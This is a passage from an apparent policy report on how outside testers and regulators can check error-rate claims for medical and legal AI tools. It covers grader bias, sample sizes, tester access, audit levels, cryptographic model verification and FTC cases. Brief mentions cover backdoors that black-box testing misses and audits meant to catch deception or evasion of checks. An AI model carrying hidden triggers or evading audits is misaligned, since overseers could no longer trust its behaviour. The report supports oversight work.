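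For this reason, a correction that works for one product can be badly wrong for another. Suppose the upgraded note tool writes in an unfamiliar style, and the grader flags 8% of its sound notes instead of 5%. The true error rate of 2% would appear as 9.4%. A tester who used the old version's correction would get 5.9% and conclude that the upgrade had made the tool worse. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found a real reversal of this kind on biology questions, and recommends checking the grader against human labels separately for each model being compared.

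The instructions given to a grader matter as much as the choice of grader. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), by the same team, audited 565 notes from three commercial products and found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of them. It then re-reviewed a sample of the suspected errors with the same model and evidence but different instructions. The model upheld 9.3% of them under a strict instruction to reject any suspected error it reasonably could, and 79% under a lenient one. The share of sampled notes containing a failure ranged from 28% to 97% depending on the standard, so two developers could publish those two figures for equally good products.

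### Sentences, notes and consultations

The same errors can look rare or common depending on whether they are counted per sentence or per note. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) is a study from Tortus, a company that makes a note-drafting tool. It found hallucinations, defined as content with no basis in the transcript, in 1.47% of the sentences in AI-drafted notes. The 450 notes contained 191 hallucinated sentences, or about 42 per 100 notes. If left uncorrected, 84 of the 191 could have changed a patient's diagnosis or treatment.

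The 450 notes came from only 25 consultations, which the researchers used in 18 experiments with different prompts and workflows. A confusing consultation can cause errors in many of the experiments, so the notes provide less information than 450 separate consultations would. If each cluster contains *m* notes and the correlation between errors within a cluster is *r*, then *n* notes are worth about

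*n* ÷ [1 + (*m* − 1)*r*]

independent ones. For example, 3,000 notes from 100 doctors, with 30 notes each and a correlation of 0.05, are worth about 1,220. The effect can be large in practice. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that allowing for clusters tripled the standard error. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an analysis that found the standard errors in typical evaluations of language models were 40% to 60% too small.

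Percentages can also hide how few errors a study found. Asgari and colleagues report that a change of prompt reduced major hallucinations by 75%, from four to one. If the two prompts were equally good, chance alone would split the five errors at least this unevenly more than a third of the time.

### Severity and refusals

Suppose that in every 1,000 notes the old version makes 30 minor errors and two major ones, and the new version makes 15 minor errors and four major ones. The new version makes 41% fewer errors, but it is worse if a major error does more than 7.5 times as much harm as a minor one. Distinguishing two major errors per 1,000 notes from four also takes a much larger test, about 11,700 notes per version.

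A weighted score can help only if the tester fixes the weights in advance and reports serious errors separately. In the Vals AI study, each answer had to meet a list of criteria worth one to three points. Claude Opus 4.8 earned 85.4% of the available points but met every criterion, with valid sources, on only 42.9% of questions. Graders also need written definitions of severity. When Fox and colleagues had two models grade the importance of the same facts without such definitions, the models agreed little more often than they would have by chance.

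Refusals affect the error rate too. Suppose version A drafts all 1,000 notes in a test and gets 40 wrong, while version B declines the 200 noisiest recordings and gets 16 of the other 800 wrong. B's error rate is 2%, half of A's. But A may have got only 16 of those same 800 wrong, in which case B is no better at drafting notes. B's refusals may still be useful, because the doctor then knows which notes to write by hand, but they also leave the doctor with more work. A fair report gives the share of recordings each version accepted and compares their error rates on the ones both accepted.

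### Other patients and later versions

A test's error rate applies only to cases like those in the test. In *One note in three*, the same products made verified failures in 43% of notes from recorded British consultations with actors as patients, but in 14% of notes from one set of scripted scenarios. If a tool gets 2% of consultations without an interpreter wrong and 8% of those with one, its overall error rate is 2.6% in a test where one consultation in ten has an interpreter, and 4.4% in a clinic where four in ten do. If the developer publishes a separate rate for each type of consultation, a clinic can calculate its own overall rate.

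Separate error rates still don't show how well the tool performs in kinds of consultation that the test left out. Few studies test systems outside their original setting. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, cites a review in which only two of 30 studies had tested their system on data from other institutions or populations.

An update creates a similar problem, because the old test result applies to a version that customers no longer use. If a company collects 300,000 error-free notes over six versions, each version has only about 50,000, which supports an upper bound of 6 errors per 100,000 notes instead of 1 per 100,000. The company can combine the results only if it has good evidence that the changes did not affect the error rate.

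Rerunning the old test on the new version provides such evidence, but showing that an update has not raised the error rate takes a large test. To rule out a rise of half a percentage point from a 2% error rate, the developer would need about 12,300 notes from each version, or about 6,300 recordings if it tests both versions on the same recordings and they share half their errors. Buyers may not know when an update has happened. Fox and colleagues could not get a version number for any of the three products they audited, so they could report only the dates they collected the notes.

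### What a test report should contain

Medical researchers already have checklists for reporting this kind of information. CONSORT-AI (2020) covers randomised trials of AI and adds 11 items to the general standard for trials, according to *Using Large Language Models to Assess the Consistency of Randomized Controlled Trials*. *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) provides a broader list that also covers tests without patients. Much of that list would suit a legal product equally well.

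| What to look for | TRIPOD-LLM item | In a report on the note-drafting tool |
|---|---|---|
| Version and date | 6a, 7c | The release, the model underneath it and the dates of the test |
| Source of the cases | 5a–5c | Clinics, languages and types of consultation |
| Sample size | 16b, 16d | Numbers of notes, consultations, doctors and errors |
| Definition of error | 7a, 7c | Whether omissions count, and whether the rate is per sentence or per note |
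| Prompts and settings | 6c, 9a | The template and instructions for each product |
| Graders | 7d | Their qualifications, instructions and agreement with each other |
| Comparator | 7e | The rival's version, and whether it worked from the same recordings |
| Funding and interests | 14a, 14b | Who paid for the test and what the authors stand to gain |
| Updating | 18 | Results for the new version, if the developer has changed the tool |

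Researchers may not follow a reporting checklist. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* applied the TRIPOD-LLM checklist to 23 studies of kidney medicine and found that many left out details of the model and prompts.

TRIPOD-LLM also has no item on refusals, and none specifically on how often a model grader misses errors or flags sound output. A reader should look for both, along with a margin of error that allows for clustered cases.

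## What access does an outside tester need?

An outsider can check most reliability claims with an ordinary customer's account, provided the developer allows enough questions and doesn't block publication. An error rate is an average over many cases, so a tester can estimate it by sampling outputs, without knowing how the model produced them. Checking some claims requires deeper access, including any claim about how often a product errs in its customers' daily work. Developers have good reasons to restrict that access, but most of them call for safeguards rather than a refusal.

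### What each kind of access can check

Researchers often describe access as black-box, grey-box or white-box, but they disagree about what "grey-box" means. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), a black-box tester can only query the model and read its outputs, while a grey-box tester also gets a limited view of its internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to words. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box" for an investigator who has a product's logs, prompts and document store but nothing from inside the model. A hospital that uses another company's model usually has this second kind of access. A contract that promises a tester "grey-box access" could mean either, so it should list what the tester will be given.

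| Access | Claims a tester can check | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Public product | Error rate on a chosen set of questions, alone or against a rival | Which version answered, and whether customers ask similar questions |
| Programming interface with a fixed version | Small differences between products, and the effect of an update | Whether customers get the same version and settings |
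| Usage logs and error reports | Error rate in ordinary use, and rare serious errors | Errors that nobody noticed, unless the tester regrades a sample |
| Search of the training data | Whether the test questions appear there | Whether the model learned from reworded copies |
| Model internals | Whether the model has hidden abilities or behaves differently under test | How often customers see an error |

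A programming interface lets the tester's software send questions automatically, which makes large samples and repeated runs practical. If the developer also keeps the version fixed, the tester can complete a long test on the same system.

Thomson Reuters' figure of about 90% accuracy for Westlaw's AI tool came from real research questions. To check whether the figure holds for customers generally, a tester would need a random sample of their questions, which only the logs contain. Logs are also the most practical source for very rare errors, because few testers could invent the 300,000 consultations needed to support an error rate below 1 in 100,000. Someone also has to regrade a sample of ordinary outputs, because error reports miss mistakes that users don't notice, such as a wrong dose that a pharmacist acts on.

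If a developer claims that a product never makes a certain error, a tester can refute the claim with one counterexample but can't confirm it by asking more questions. *Expanding External Access* points out that sampling cannot efficiently cover the vast range of possible inputs, and that black-box methods have proved unreliable at finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour. Access to a model's internals helps with such problems, but it adds much less to an estimate of an average error rate.

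Searching the training data for test questions is meant to protect the test, but it can spoil the test if it reveals private questions to the developer. The tester should therefore finish the scored run first, or search in an environment where the developer cannot see the questions.

### What gets in the way

Some software licences forbid customers to publish performance tests. Lawyers call such a term a DeWitt clause, after David DeWitt, a University of Wisconsin researcher whose unflattering test results in the 1980s led the database company Oracle to adopt one. Other contracts restrict how customers can test. LexisNexis bans automated access, so the Stanford team pasted its questions in by hand, which is practical for 200 questions but not for 20,000. A company can also refuse to sell a tester the product, as Thomson Reuters did at first.

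Updates can change a product halfway through a test, as may have happened with Lexis+ AI in the Stanford study, and some products have no version number that an outsider can check. One changed answer doesn't prove the product has changed, because a language model may answer the same question differently each time. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that this happens on commercial services even at a temperature of zero, a setting that should remove the randomness. To detect a change, a tester without a fixed version has to repeat a large part of the test and compare error rates.

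Results that don't state the model version or test date quickly lose their value. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) repeated 50 widely cited experiments on 20 newer models and found that 44% of the effects had largely disappeared by September 2026. One of the original studies found in 2023 that 55% of the citations in ChatGPT's literature reviews were fake. Recent models rarely invent citations when given the same prompts, though some still do.

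Developers may also allow too little time. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports that some have demanded very fast turnarounds from outside evaluators. If a company gave a tester three weeks with its note-drafting tool, ten full-time reviewers spending three minutes on each note could check about 24,000 notes. If they found no severe errors, they could support a claim that the error rate is below 1 in 8,000, but not that it is below 1 in 100,000.

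Sometimes the organisation that uses a system can't supply the evidence. When Michigan's auditor general asked the state's unemployment agency for data on an automated system, the agency depended on an outside company, FAST Enterprises, to produce it. According to an account cited by Kalkar and colleagues, the agency failed to provide credible, complete and timely data, which delayed later audits. Kalkar and colleagues want developers to have a duty to share such information with whoever evaluates the system in use.

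Real cases also contain confidential information about other people. An American hospital generally needs patients' permission or a review board's waiver to give their records to outside researchers, unless it removes identifying details. Those details are hard to remove from a recorded consultation, because a voice can identify a patient. A law firm that shows a client's privileged documents to an outsider may lose the right to keep them out of court.

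Developers have their own reasons for caution:

- **Trade secrets.** A company that starts from a public model may own little besides its prompts, retrieval rules and document library, and a tester could pass them to a rival. Theft is a real risk in this industry. At least two leading AI companies have had research secrets stolen, according to Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*.
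- **Security.** Thousands of automated queries can look like an attempt to copy the model or the library behind it.
- **Misuse of the product.** A tester may set a product tasks it was never meant to do, which was Thomson Reuters' complaint about the first Stanford test.

These arguments are good reasons to check who the tester is and limit what the tester can copy, but they give little reason to prevent publication of an error rate, which reveals almost nothing about how a product works. If the tester has misused the product, the developer can say so in a published reply.

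### How much an auditor takes on trust

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how far readers can rely on an audit. At higher levels, the auditor sees more and relies less on the company's word. The costs below are their rough estimates, and the last column gives their forecasts from January 2026.

| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor takes on trust | When feasible |
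|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Most of what the company says about its own practices | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Years; several million dollars a year | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Possibly early 2027 |
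| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | That nobody has an unknown way to evade the checks or break well-studied cryptography | Possibly late 2027 |

An AAL-1 auditor tests several versions of one system through a programming interface, reads a limited set of internal documents and interviews a few key staff. An AAL-2 auditor also repeats some of the company's own evaluations and checks that the model under audit is the one customers use. AAL-3 adds continuous monitoring and full access to every model. An AAL-4 audit would have several independent teams inspect buildings at short notice and test computer chips for tampering.

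AAL-2 now looks feasible when a company cooperates. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (METR, 2026) describes a one-month pilot in which METR, a nonprofit evaluator, assessed AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company equipment and access to internal tools, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026). *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) compares this to an employee's access. AAL-3 is much further off because it requires an engagement lasting several years and monitoring tools that developers have not yet built.

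Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had less information when they assessed part of Anthropic's risk report for METR. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* relied solely on the company's internal version of the report, and they describe the review as relatively lightweight.

Brundage and colleagues wrote their scheme for the safety and security claims of companies that build the most capable general models, and they recommend auditing the whole company. Much of that audit is unnecessary for checking one product's error rate. For example, AAL-3 and AAL-4 are meant to catch deception such as a developer secretly training another model, which matters little to a hospital choosing a note-drafting tool.

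Other parts of the scheme apply well here. Brundage and colleagues warn that an auditor may examine a company's best-behaved system and miss a worse one. A hospital would have that problem if it bought a cheaper tier of the drug-dosing tool without the library. They also warn that a change to prompts, filters or document sources can make an audit out of date even if the model stays the same.

Catching a company that reports only its favourable evaluations requires an AAL-2 audit, because the auditor has to see the other results. An outsider who tests a product through an ordinary account cannot tell whether the advertised score was the best of ten. An auditor could apply AAL-2 methods to a single claim about a single product, which should cost much less than auditing a whole company, though a small legal software firm might still be unable to afford it.

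The scheme also focuses on evidence the developer holds, but much of the evidence about errors models make in use is in the records of hospitals and law firms. Even full access can't make up for a test that is too small.

### Rules for settling disputes over access

Kalkar and colleagues set out access rules for independent verification organizations (IVOs), bodies that a government would license to check AI systems. Before testing begins, the tester writes and records a plan stating the question, the system version, the intended use, the people affected, the methods and the evidence required. The tester explains any later change to the plan, and the final report separates the planned tests from those added during the work. The plan serves as both a preregistration and an access request, so a developer can object to a particular item before the test starts instead of attacking the whole study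 afterwards.

Kalkar and colleagues propose that an oversight body decide whether each request for access is proportionate. A developer that objected would have to propose an alternative, such as a summary in place of raw logs. If the two sides still disagreed, a neutral arbitrator would make a binding decision. Testers who mishandled confidential material would face penalties, including loss of their licence. These penalties are reasonable, since developers would be required to open their records.

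Some evidence may still be missing, because nobody collected it or the company refuses to release it. Kalkar and colleagues would let the tester report "insufficient evidence" as a valid finding. Otherwise a company could withhold its worst records and receive a clean report based on the rest. If a company refuses access without good reason, Brundage and colleagues would have the auditor assume the missing evidence is unfavourable (an "adverse inference"), as financial auditors sometimes do. Kalkar and colleagues' rule is safer when patient confidentiality might explain the gap, but the tougher rule makes more sense when a company advertises a figure from its own tests and refuses to show them.

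The EU's Digital Services Act already has a procedure like this. Article 40 lets approved researchers obtain internal data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The researchers apply to a national regulator and must show that the data and the length of access they request are necessary and proportionate. They must also be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and publish their results free of charge. A company can ask the regulator to change the request only if it doesn't have the data, or if releasing it would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. The company must then suggest another way to meet the request, and the regulator decides.

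The most useful feature of Article 40 is that a company's trade secret claim leads to negotiation over access rather than an outright refusal. But the right of access is for research into systemic risks, such as threats to elections or public health, and it applies to services far larger than any legal research tool. It also gives researchers data, whereas someone testing an AI product needs to run new cases. A similar law for specialised AI would have to cover smaller companies and include a right to test.

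Access agreements also need rules for publication. A veto is much worse for readers than a redaction, because it can keep the whole report from appearing. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues, though it made no redactions. The terms were better for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material.

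Kalkar and colleagues propose giving the full report to the company and the oversight body, and giving the public a shorter statement of what the tester examined, the result and its limits. The company could dispute a finding or fix the fault, and the tester would then retest the product. A developer that said its latest version had solved the problem, as LexisNexis did, would have to let an outside tester check that claim.

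### Secure rooms, hospitals and legal protection

Brundage and colleagues recommend that AI audits use arrangements similar to those of companies considering a merger, which often need to study each other's secrets before committing to the deal. These companies use "clean rooms", which are isolated places or computer systems, and "clean teams", whose members take no part in decisions where the information could create a conflict. In an AI audit, the auditor works at the company's premises or on a locked-down device and leaves with conclusions instead of copies of confidential material. The company must also be unable to watch the test, or it could learn the questions and prepare the next version of its model for them.

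The simplest way to protect patient records is to run the test inside the hospital. The Michigan researchers could check Epic's sepsis model against real patients' records because their university runs the hospital. An outside tester could send a hospital its software and grading rules, have clinicians grade the outputs on site, and take away only the totals. A law firm could host the same kind of test on its closed cases. But few outsiders could check the grades, so the tester should send at least one grader of its own who accepts the hospital's confidentiality rules.

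Testers who have no agreement with the developer need legal protection. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) asks companies not to sue people who test products in good faith and follow established rules for disclosing flaws, and not to close their accounts. It argues that the company should not be the sole judge of good faith, as Meta and Anthropic were under their policies at the time. That condition is essential because a company is most likely to doubt a tester's good faith when the results are embarrassing. A company's promise doesn't bind patients or clients, so it can't give a tester the right to use their records.

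### Proving which model earned a score

A developer could publish a genuine score and then serve a cheaper model without customers noticing. Cryptography can let customers check for this without revealing the model's weights. The developer first publishes a commitment, a short code computed from the weights that in practice no other set of weights could match. It then attaches a proof to each answer, showing that the committed weights produced it. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024) proposed attaching such proofs to a benchmark score and to later answers, so that a customer could confirm that the same model produced both.

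Until recently this was far too slow for large models. In February, the best method of this kind was thousands of times slower than running a model normally, according to *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026). In November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype the company built with academic and industry partners. It needs about 72 times the usual computing power, or about 94 times under the heaviest load tested, according to Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

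Proving the answer to every customer's question would still take too long, but it might be practical for a test. FlashProve handles about 110 tokens a second on one high-end chip, and checking the proof for a 1,024-token request takes about 17 seconds. Proving the answers to 500 such requests would therefore take about 80 minutes, and checking the proofs would take less than two and a half hours. A legal research tool would take longer because it reads many pages of documents before it answers.

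Pogorelec also describes a weakness in the prototype. The team has mathematically proved that its protocol is sound, but doesn't guarantee that the published paper, the formal version of the protocol and the software all match. So far the team has tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a model whose weights anyone can download.

Secure hardware is the main alternative. The developer loads an encrypted model into a sealed part of a computer, the tester loads encrypted questions, and neither can read the other's material. *TRUCE* (2024) proposed this to keep benchmarks private. *Attestable Audits* (2025) adds a signed record of the score, which users can later check against the model that is answering them. It also lets the developer audit a compressed copy of the model, but someone then has to show that the full model performs about as well.

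*ZK-SR117* (2026) reports that banks already use secure hardware to prove compliance without revealing their data, although the examiner then has to trust the chip's manufacturer. The method is at an earlier stage for advanced AI. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried it for evaluations, but only on small systems not in commercial use.

*AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that proving which version of a model is running already appears practical and commercially useful, partly because developers want to detect tampering with their own systems. But a proof about the weights doesn't cover the rest of a specialised product. A developer could keep the model it committed to but change the prompts or remove half of the legal library. It could also report and prove only the best of ten scores. To prevent this, the developer would also have to commit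 to the prompts, the library and the test plan before it saw the questions.

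## What does the law require a developer to have behind a claim?

American law requires a company to have evidence for an objective advertising claim before making it. But regulators usually ask for that evidence only during an investigation, and they rarely publish it. Some medical software also needs a regulator's permission before sale, and the regulator bases that decision mostly on tests the developer ran or paid for. In the European Union, developers of high-risk AI will have to declare how accurate their systems are, but not until December 2027 at the earliest. No one routinely repeats the developer's tests under any of these rules.

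### The reasonable basis rule

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising in the United States, established the rule in a 1972 case about a sunburn remedy. Pfizer had advertised that the product anaesthetised nerves in sunburned skin, and the FTC decided that the company needed support for this claim before making it, according to the law firm Davis+Gilbert. *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test*, a law review note on the case, points out that an unsupported claim breaks the rule even if it is true.

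The FTC (1984) later explained in a policy statement that customers assume a company has a reasonable basis for an objective claim, and would be less likely to rely on the claim if they knew the company had none. "40% fewer errors" is an objective claim, but "a smarter way to work" probably isn't, because nobody could test it.

The FTC uses six factors to decide how much evidence a claim needs. The table applies them to the hypothetical drug-dosing tool whose maker advertises 40% fewer errors than a general model.

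| Factor | The drug-dosing tool |
|---|---|
| Type of claim | A precise figure that a hospital can't easily check for itself |
| Product | Software that staff rely on when they give medicines |
| Consequences of a false claim | A patient could get a harmful dose |
| Benefits of a truthful claim | Hospitals could choose the safer tool |
| Cost of getting evidence | Low, compared with a drug trial |
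| What experts think is reasonable | Probably a test on realistic questions, with graders who don't know which system gave each answer |

Most of these factors favour a strict standard. The company's evidence is a test of 500 textbook questions, on which the tool made 30 errors and the general model made 50, a reduction of 40%. If the two sets of results are independent, the 95% confidence interval for that reduction runs from about 7% to about 61%. The test is reasonable support for "fewer errors on textbook questions", weaker support for the 40% figure, and no support for a claim about the questions ward staff ask.

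A company must have the evidence it says it has. If an advertisement uses a phrase such as "tests prove", the FTC expects at least that level of proof. A developer that advertises "independent testing" would therefore need a test that supports the advertised claim and was done by someone independent of the developer.

A company breaks the law if it has no reasonable basis for a claim when it makes it, even if it runs a good test later. The FTC may consider later evidence when it decides whether to bring a case, how sound the original evidence was, or how strict an order to impose.

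The FTC also said in 1984 that it would request evidence from companies privately, and that these investigations would rarely become public before they ended. A hospital therefore can't assume from the FTC's silence about a product that anyone has checked its maker's claims.

Competitors can also sue under the federal Lanham Act, but they generally have to prove that a claim is false or misleading, not just that the advertiser lacks evidence for it. If an advertisement cites tests, however, a competitor can win by showing that the tests don't support the claim. This gives developers a reason to stay vague, because an advertisement that mentions no tests is harder for a competitor to challenge.

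### When a claim needs a clinical trial

The FTC usually requires "competent and reliable scientific evidence" for claims about health. This means studies that qualified people have conducted and evaluated objectively, using methods that experts in the field accept as reliable. Sometimes the FTC accepts only a randomised trial.

The leading case involved POM Wonderful, a company that advertised its pomegranate juice as a way to treat or prevent heart disease, prostate cancer and erectile dysfunction. POM and its owners had spent more than $35 million on research. But some advertisements promoted a 30% reduction in arterial plaque from a study of 19 patients, even after a later study of nearly 300 people had found no significant benefit by its end.

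In 2015 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the FTC's finding that POM had deceived customers. The court also let the FTC require at least one randomised controlled trial before POM made any more claims about disease. The FTC had wanted two, but the court ruled that the agency had not justified a blanket demand for a second trial, which could keep truthful and useful information from the public.

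The type of evidence an AI developer needs should likewise depend on what it claims. If a company advertises that its sepsis alert reduces deaths, it would probably need a randomised trial, because that is a claim about patients' health. If it claims only that the alert misses fewer cases than a rival's, a good comparison on patients' records could be enough. A trial would be a poor way to find out whether a legal research tool invents citations, because a lawyer can look them up.

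A standard based on what experts accept is less useful in a field where experts haven't settled on a method. The law firm Crowell wrote in *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025) that the standards for AI performance claims are still developing. Exam-style tests are so common in medical AI that a developer could truthfully call its exam score the kind of evidence its field normally uses, even though such a score is weak evidence of how well a model would work on a ward.

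### Pieces Technologies and the rate of 1 in 100,000

The best-known legal dispute over a specialised model's error rate involved Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarises patients' condition and treatment for hospital staff. According to the Texas Attorney General's office, at least four major Texas hospitals were giving the company their patients' data in real time.

Pieces advertised a "critical hallucination rate" and a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 0.001%. It also gave the severe rate as fewer than 1 per 100,000. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reported that the company had generated more than 5.4 million summaries. At the advertised rate, those summaries would have contained at most about 54 severe hallucinations.

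In September 2024 the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, announced a settlement with the company. According to WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims*, he alleged that the company's figures were inaccurate and might have deceived hospitals about the product's accuracy and safety, in breach of the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act.

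Pieces denied wrongdoing and maintained that its stated rate was accurate, according to Quarles' *Texas Attorney General Obtains Settlement of Alleged False and Misleading Statements*. In a statement quoted by Alder, editor of *The HIPAA Journal*, the company said that the agreement did not mention the safety of its products and that there was no evidence of risk to the public. It added that the industry had no common system for classifying the risk of hallucinations in hospital summaries.

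Pieces was right that it had no standard definition to follow, but without one, hospitals could not tell what the figure meant unless the company explained it. A spokesperson told Healthcare Dive that the company's system picked summaries at random, a second AI model flagged any that might contain a severe hallucination, and a doctor reviewed those.

Random selection is a good start, and a doctor's review should remove false alarms. But if the doctor sees only the flagged summaries, nobody finds the errors that the second model misses. If that model caught half of all errors, the true rate would be twice the reported one. Even if every error were detected, supporting the claim would require about 300,000 reviewed summaries with no severe error. Pieces had produced enough summaries for this, but the settlement did not establish how many the company had reviewed or what the true rate was.

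For five years, whenever Pieces advertises a measure of its AI's output, it must either disclose what the measure means and how the company calculated it, or hire an independent auditor whose findings support the claim. The agreement also bars the company from misrepresenting its products' accuracy or its testing methods. Pieces must tell customers what kinds of data and models it used in training and disclose known or reasonably knowable limitations, including risks to patients.

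The settlement imposed no fine, although Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024) notes that Texas law allows up to $10,000 per violation. The settlement's disclosure terms are still useful, because a buyer most needs a definition and a method to question a figure like this one. The auditor option may be less useful to a hospital, which could receive the conclusion of an auditor hired by the company instead of the method itself.

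### Workado's 98% and DoNotPay's robot lawyer

Workado sold a tool that estimates whether a person or an AI model wrote a text. It advertised 98.3% accuracy and said it had trained the tool on blog posts, Wikipedia entries and other material. The FTC's *In the Matter of Workado, LLC, Complaint* alleges that the company had neither built nor trained the underlying model, which students in Norway had made for an undergraduate thesis and posted online for anyone to use.

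The students had trained their model to recognise research abstracts written by ChatGPT, and the 98.3% came from their test on academic text. In their published tests on other kinds of text, its best accuracy was 74.5%, and it recognised only 53.2% of the AI-written passages. Workado's customers mostly submitted marketing copy and other everyday writing. On the students' figures, the tool's error rate on non-academic text was at least 25.5%, 15 times the advertised 1.7%.

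The FTC did not need to run its own test, because the students' results already showed that the tool was far less accurate than advertised. But its press release mistakenly gave the accuracy on general text as 53%, which is the share of AI-written text that the model caught. An FTC official also called the tool no better than a coin toss. If the 53% and the 74.5% accuracy came from the same test, with equal amounts of human and AI writing, the model correctly cleared about 96% of the human writing, whereas a coin toss would wrongly flag half of it.

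The order against Workado became final on 28 August 2025, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues*. Under the terms set out in the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025), Workado can't advertise how well its detection products work without evidence that is sufficient in "quantity, quality, and timeliness". It must also keep that evidence and post a description of it on its website no later than a day after making a claim.

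The word "timeliness" could matter when a developer repeats an old accuracy figure after an update.

None of the terms required a payment. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim, but it can seek up to $53,088 for each breach of a final order. The weak penalty for a first offence limits how much the rule deters companies the FTC hasn't yet investigated.

DoNotPay, which called its subscription service "the world's first robot lawyer", had even less evidence. The FTC's *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc., Complaint* alleges that the company never tested whether the service performed like a human lawyer, that its employees had not checked the quality of most of the legal documents and advice, and that it had hired no lawyers to do so. Its website also featured praise that seemed to come from the *Los Angeles Times*, but a high school student had written it on the newspaper's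 site for young people.

In January 2025 the FTC finalised a settlement in which DoNotPay paid $193,000 and neither admitted nor denied the allegations. FTC's *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc., Decision and Order* requires the company to have competent and reliable evidence for any claim about the "relative or absolute performance" of its products, including both comparisons with rivals and accuracy figures. The evidence must also be sufficient "in light of the entire body" of relevant and reliable evidence, so the company can't rely on one good result and ignore the bad ones.

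For five years after DoNotPay last makes a claim, it must also keep any test or study that contradicts the claim, and the FTC can inspect these records. This only partly remedies selective publication, because the company doesn't have to show the contrary results to anyone else. But if every developer had to keep such records, a regulator that doubted a claim could find out whether the advertised score was the best of ten results.

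These orders bind only DoNotPay and Workado, and both cases were fairly easy. DoNotPay had done almost no testing, and Workado relied on a test of the wrong kind of text. The FTC did not have to judge a developer that had run a real test on relevant questions but had written the questions, chosen the rival and graded the answers itself. Most developers of specialised models have this sort of evidence, and it is unclear how the FTC would treat it.

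### The inquiry into Anthropic and OpenAI

The FTC's current investigation of AI companies is much larger, but it may have little to do with error rates. In October 2026 the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, as part of an inquiry that began in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Curi (2026) first reported the news for Axios in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*.

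Axios's unnamed source said each demand ran to more than 50 pages and covered security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). On 26 October the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, Curi reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

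These are demands for evidence, not accusations. The request for marketing materials could lead the FTC to ask what supports the companies' claims about accuracy. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Investigates Possible ChatGPT Harms* describes an earlier FTC demand for all of OpenAI's advertisements and public statements about its products' capabilities and accuracy.

The FTC also uses the word "accuracy" in a separate, more political dispute. In July 2026 it proposed a policy statement warning that companies could deceive consumers if they "alter or steer" a model's output to comply with state AI laws, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026) replied that a language model has no neutral, accurate state to return to, and that the proposal would violate the constitutional right to free speech.

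Even these critics accept that the FTC can police AI companies' marketing claims. They also agree that accuracy has a clear meaning for some systems, such as diagnostic tools that testers can check against known answers. Whatever happens to the proposal, a company that advertises a 98% accuracy rate will still need evidence for it.

### What clearance of a medical device verifies

Software that diagnoses disease or guides treatment can count as a medical device in the United States, and many such products need the FDA's permission before they go on sale. Nearly all AI devices get it through a process called 510(k), in which the company argues that its product is "substantially equivalent" to an earlier device already legally on the market, known as the predicate.

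The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. If its technology is different, the company must also show that the difference raises no new kinds of safety question and that the device is at least as safe and effective as the predicate. A novel device of low or moderate risk can instead take the De Novo route, in which the company must show directly that the device is safe and effective. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence.

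Evidence that an AI device is accurate usually comes from testing it on stored scans or records that the developer did not use in training. Doctors supply the reference answers, and the company reports how often the software's answers match. The company, or a contractor it pays, selects the cases and runs the test. FDA staff review the report and can ask for more information, but they don't normally run the software on their own cases. For new drugs, the agency also checks the raw data.

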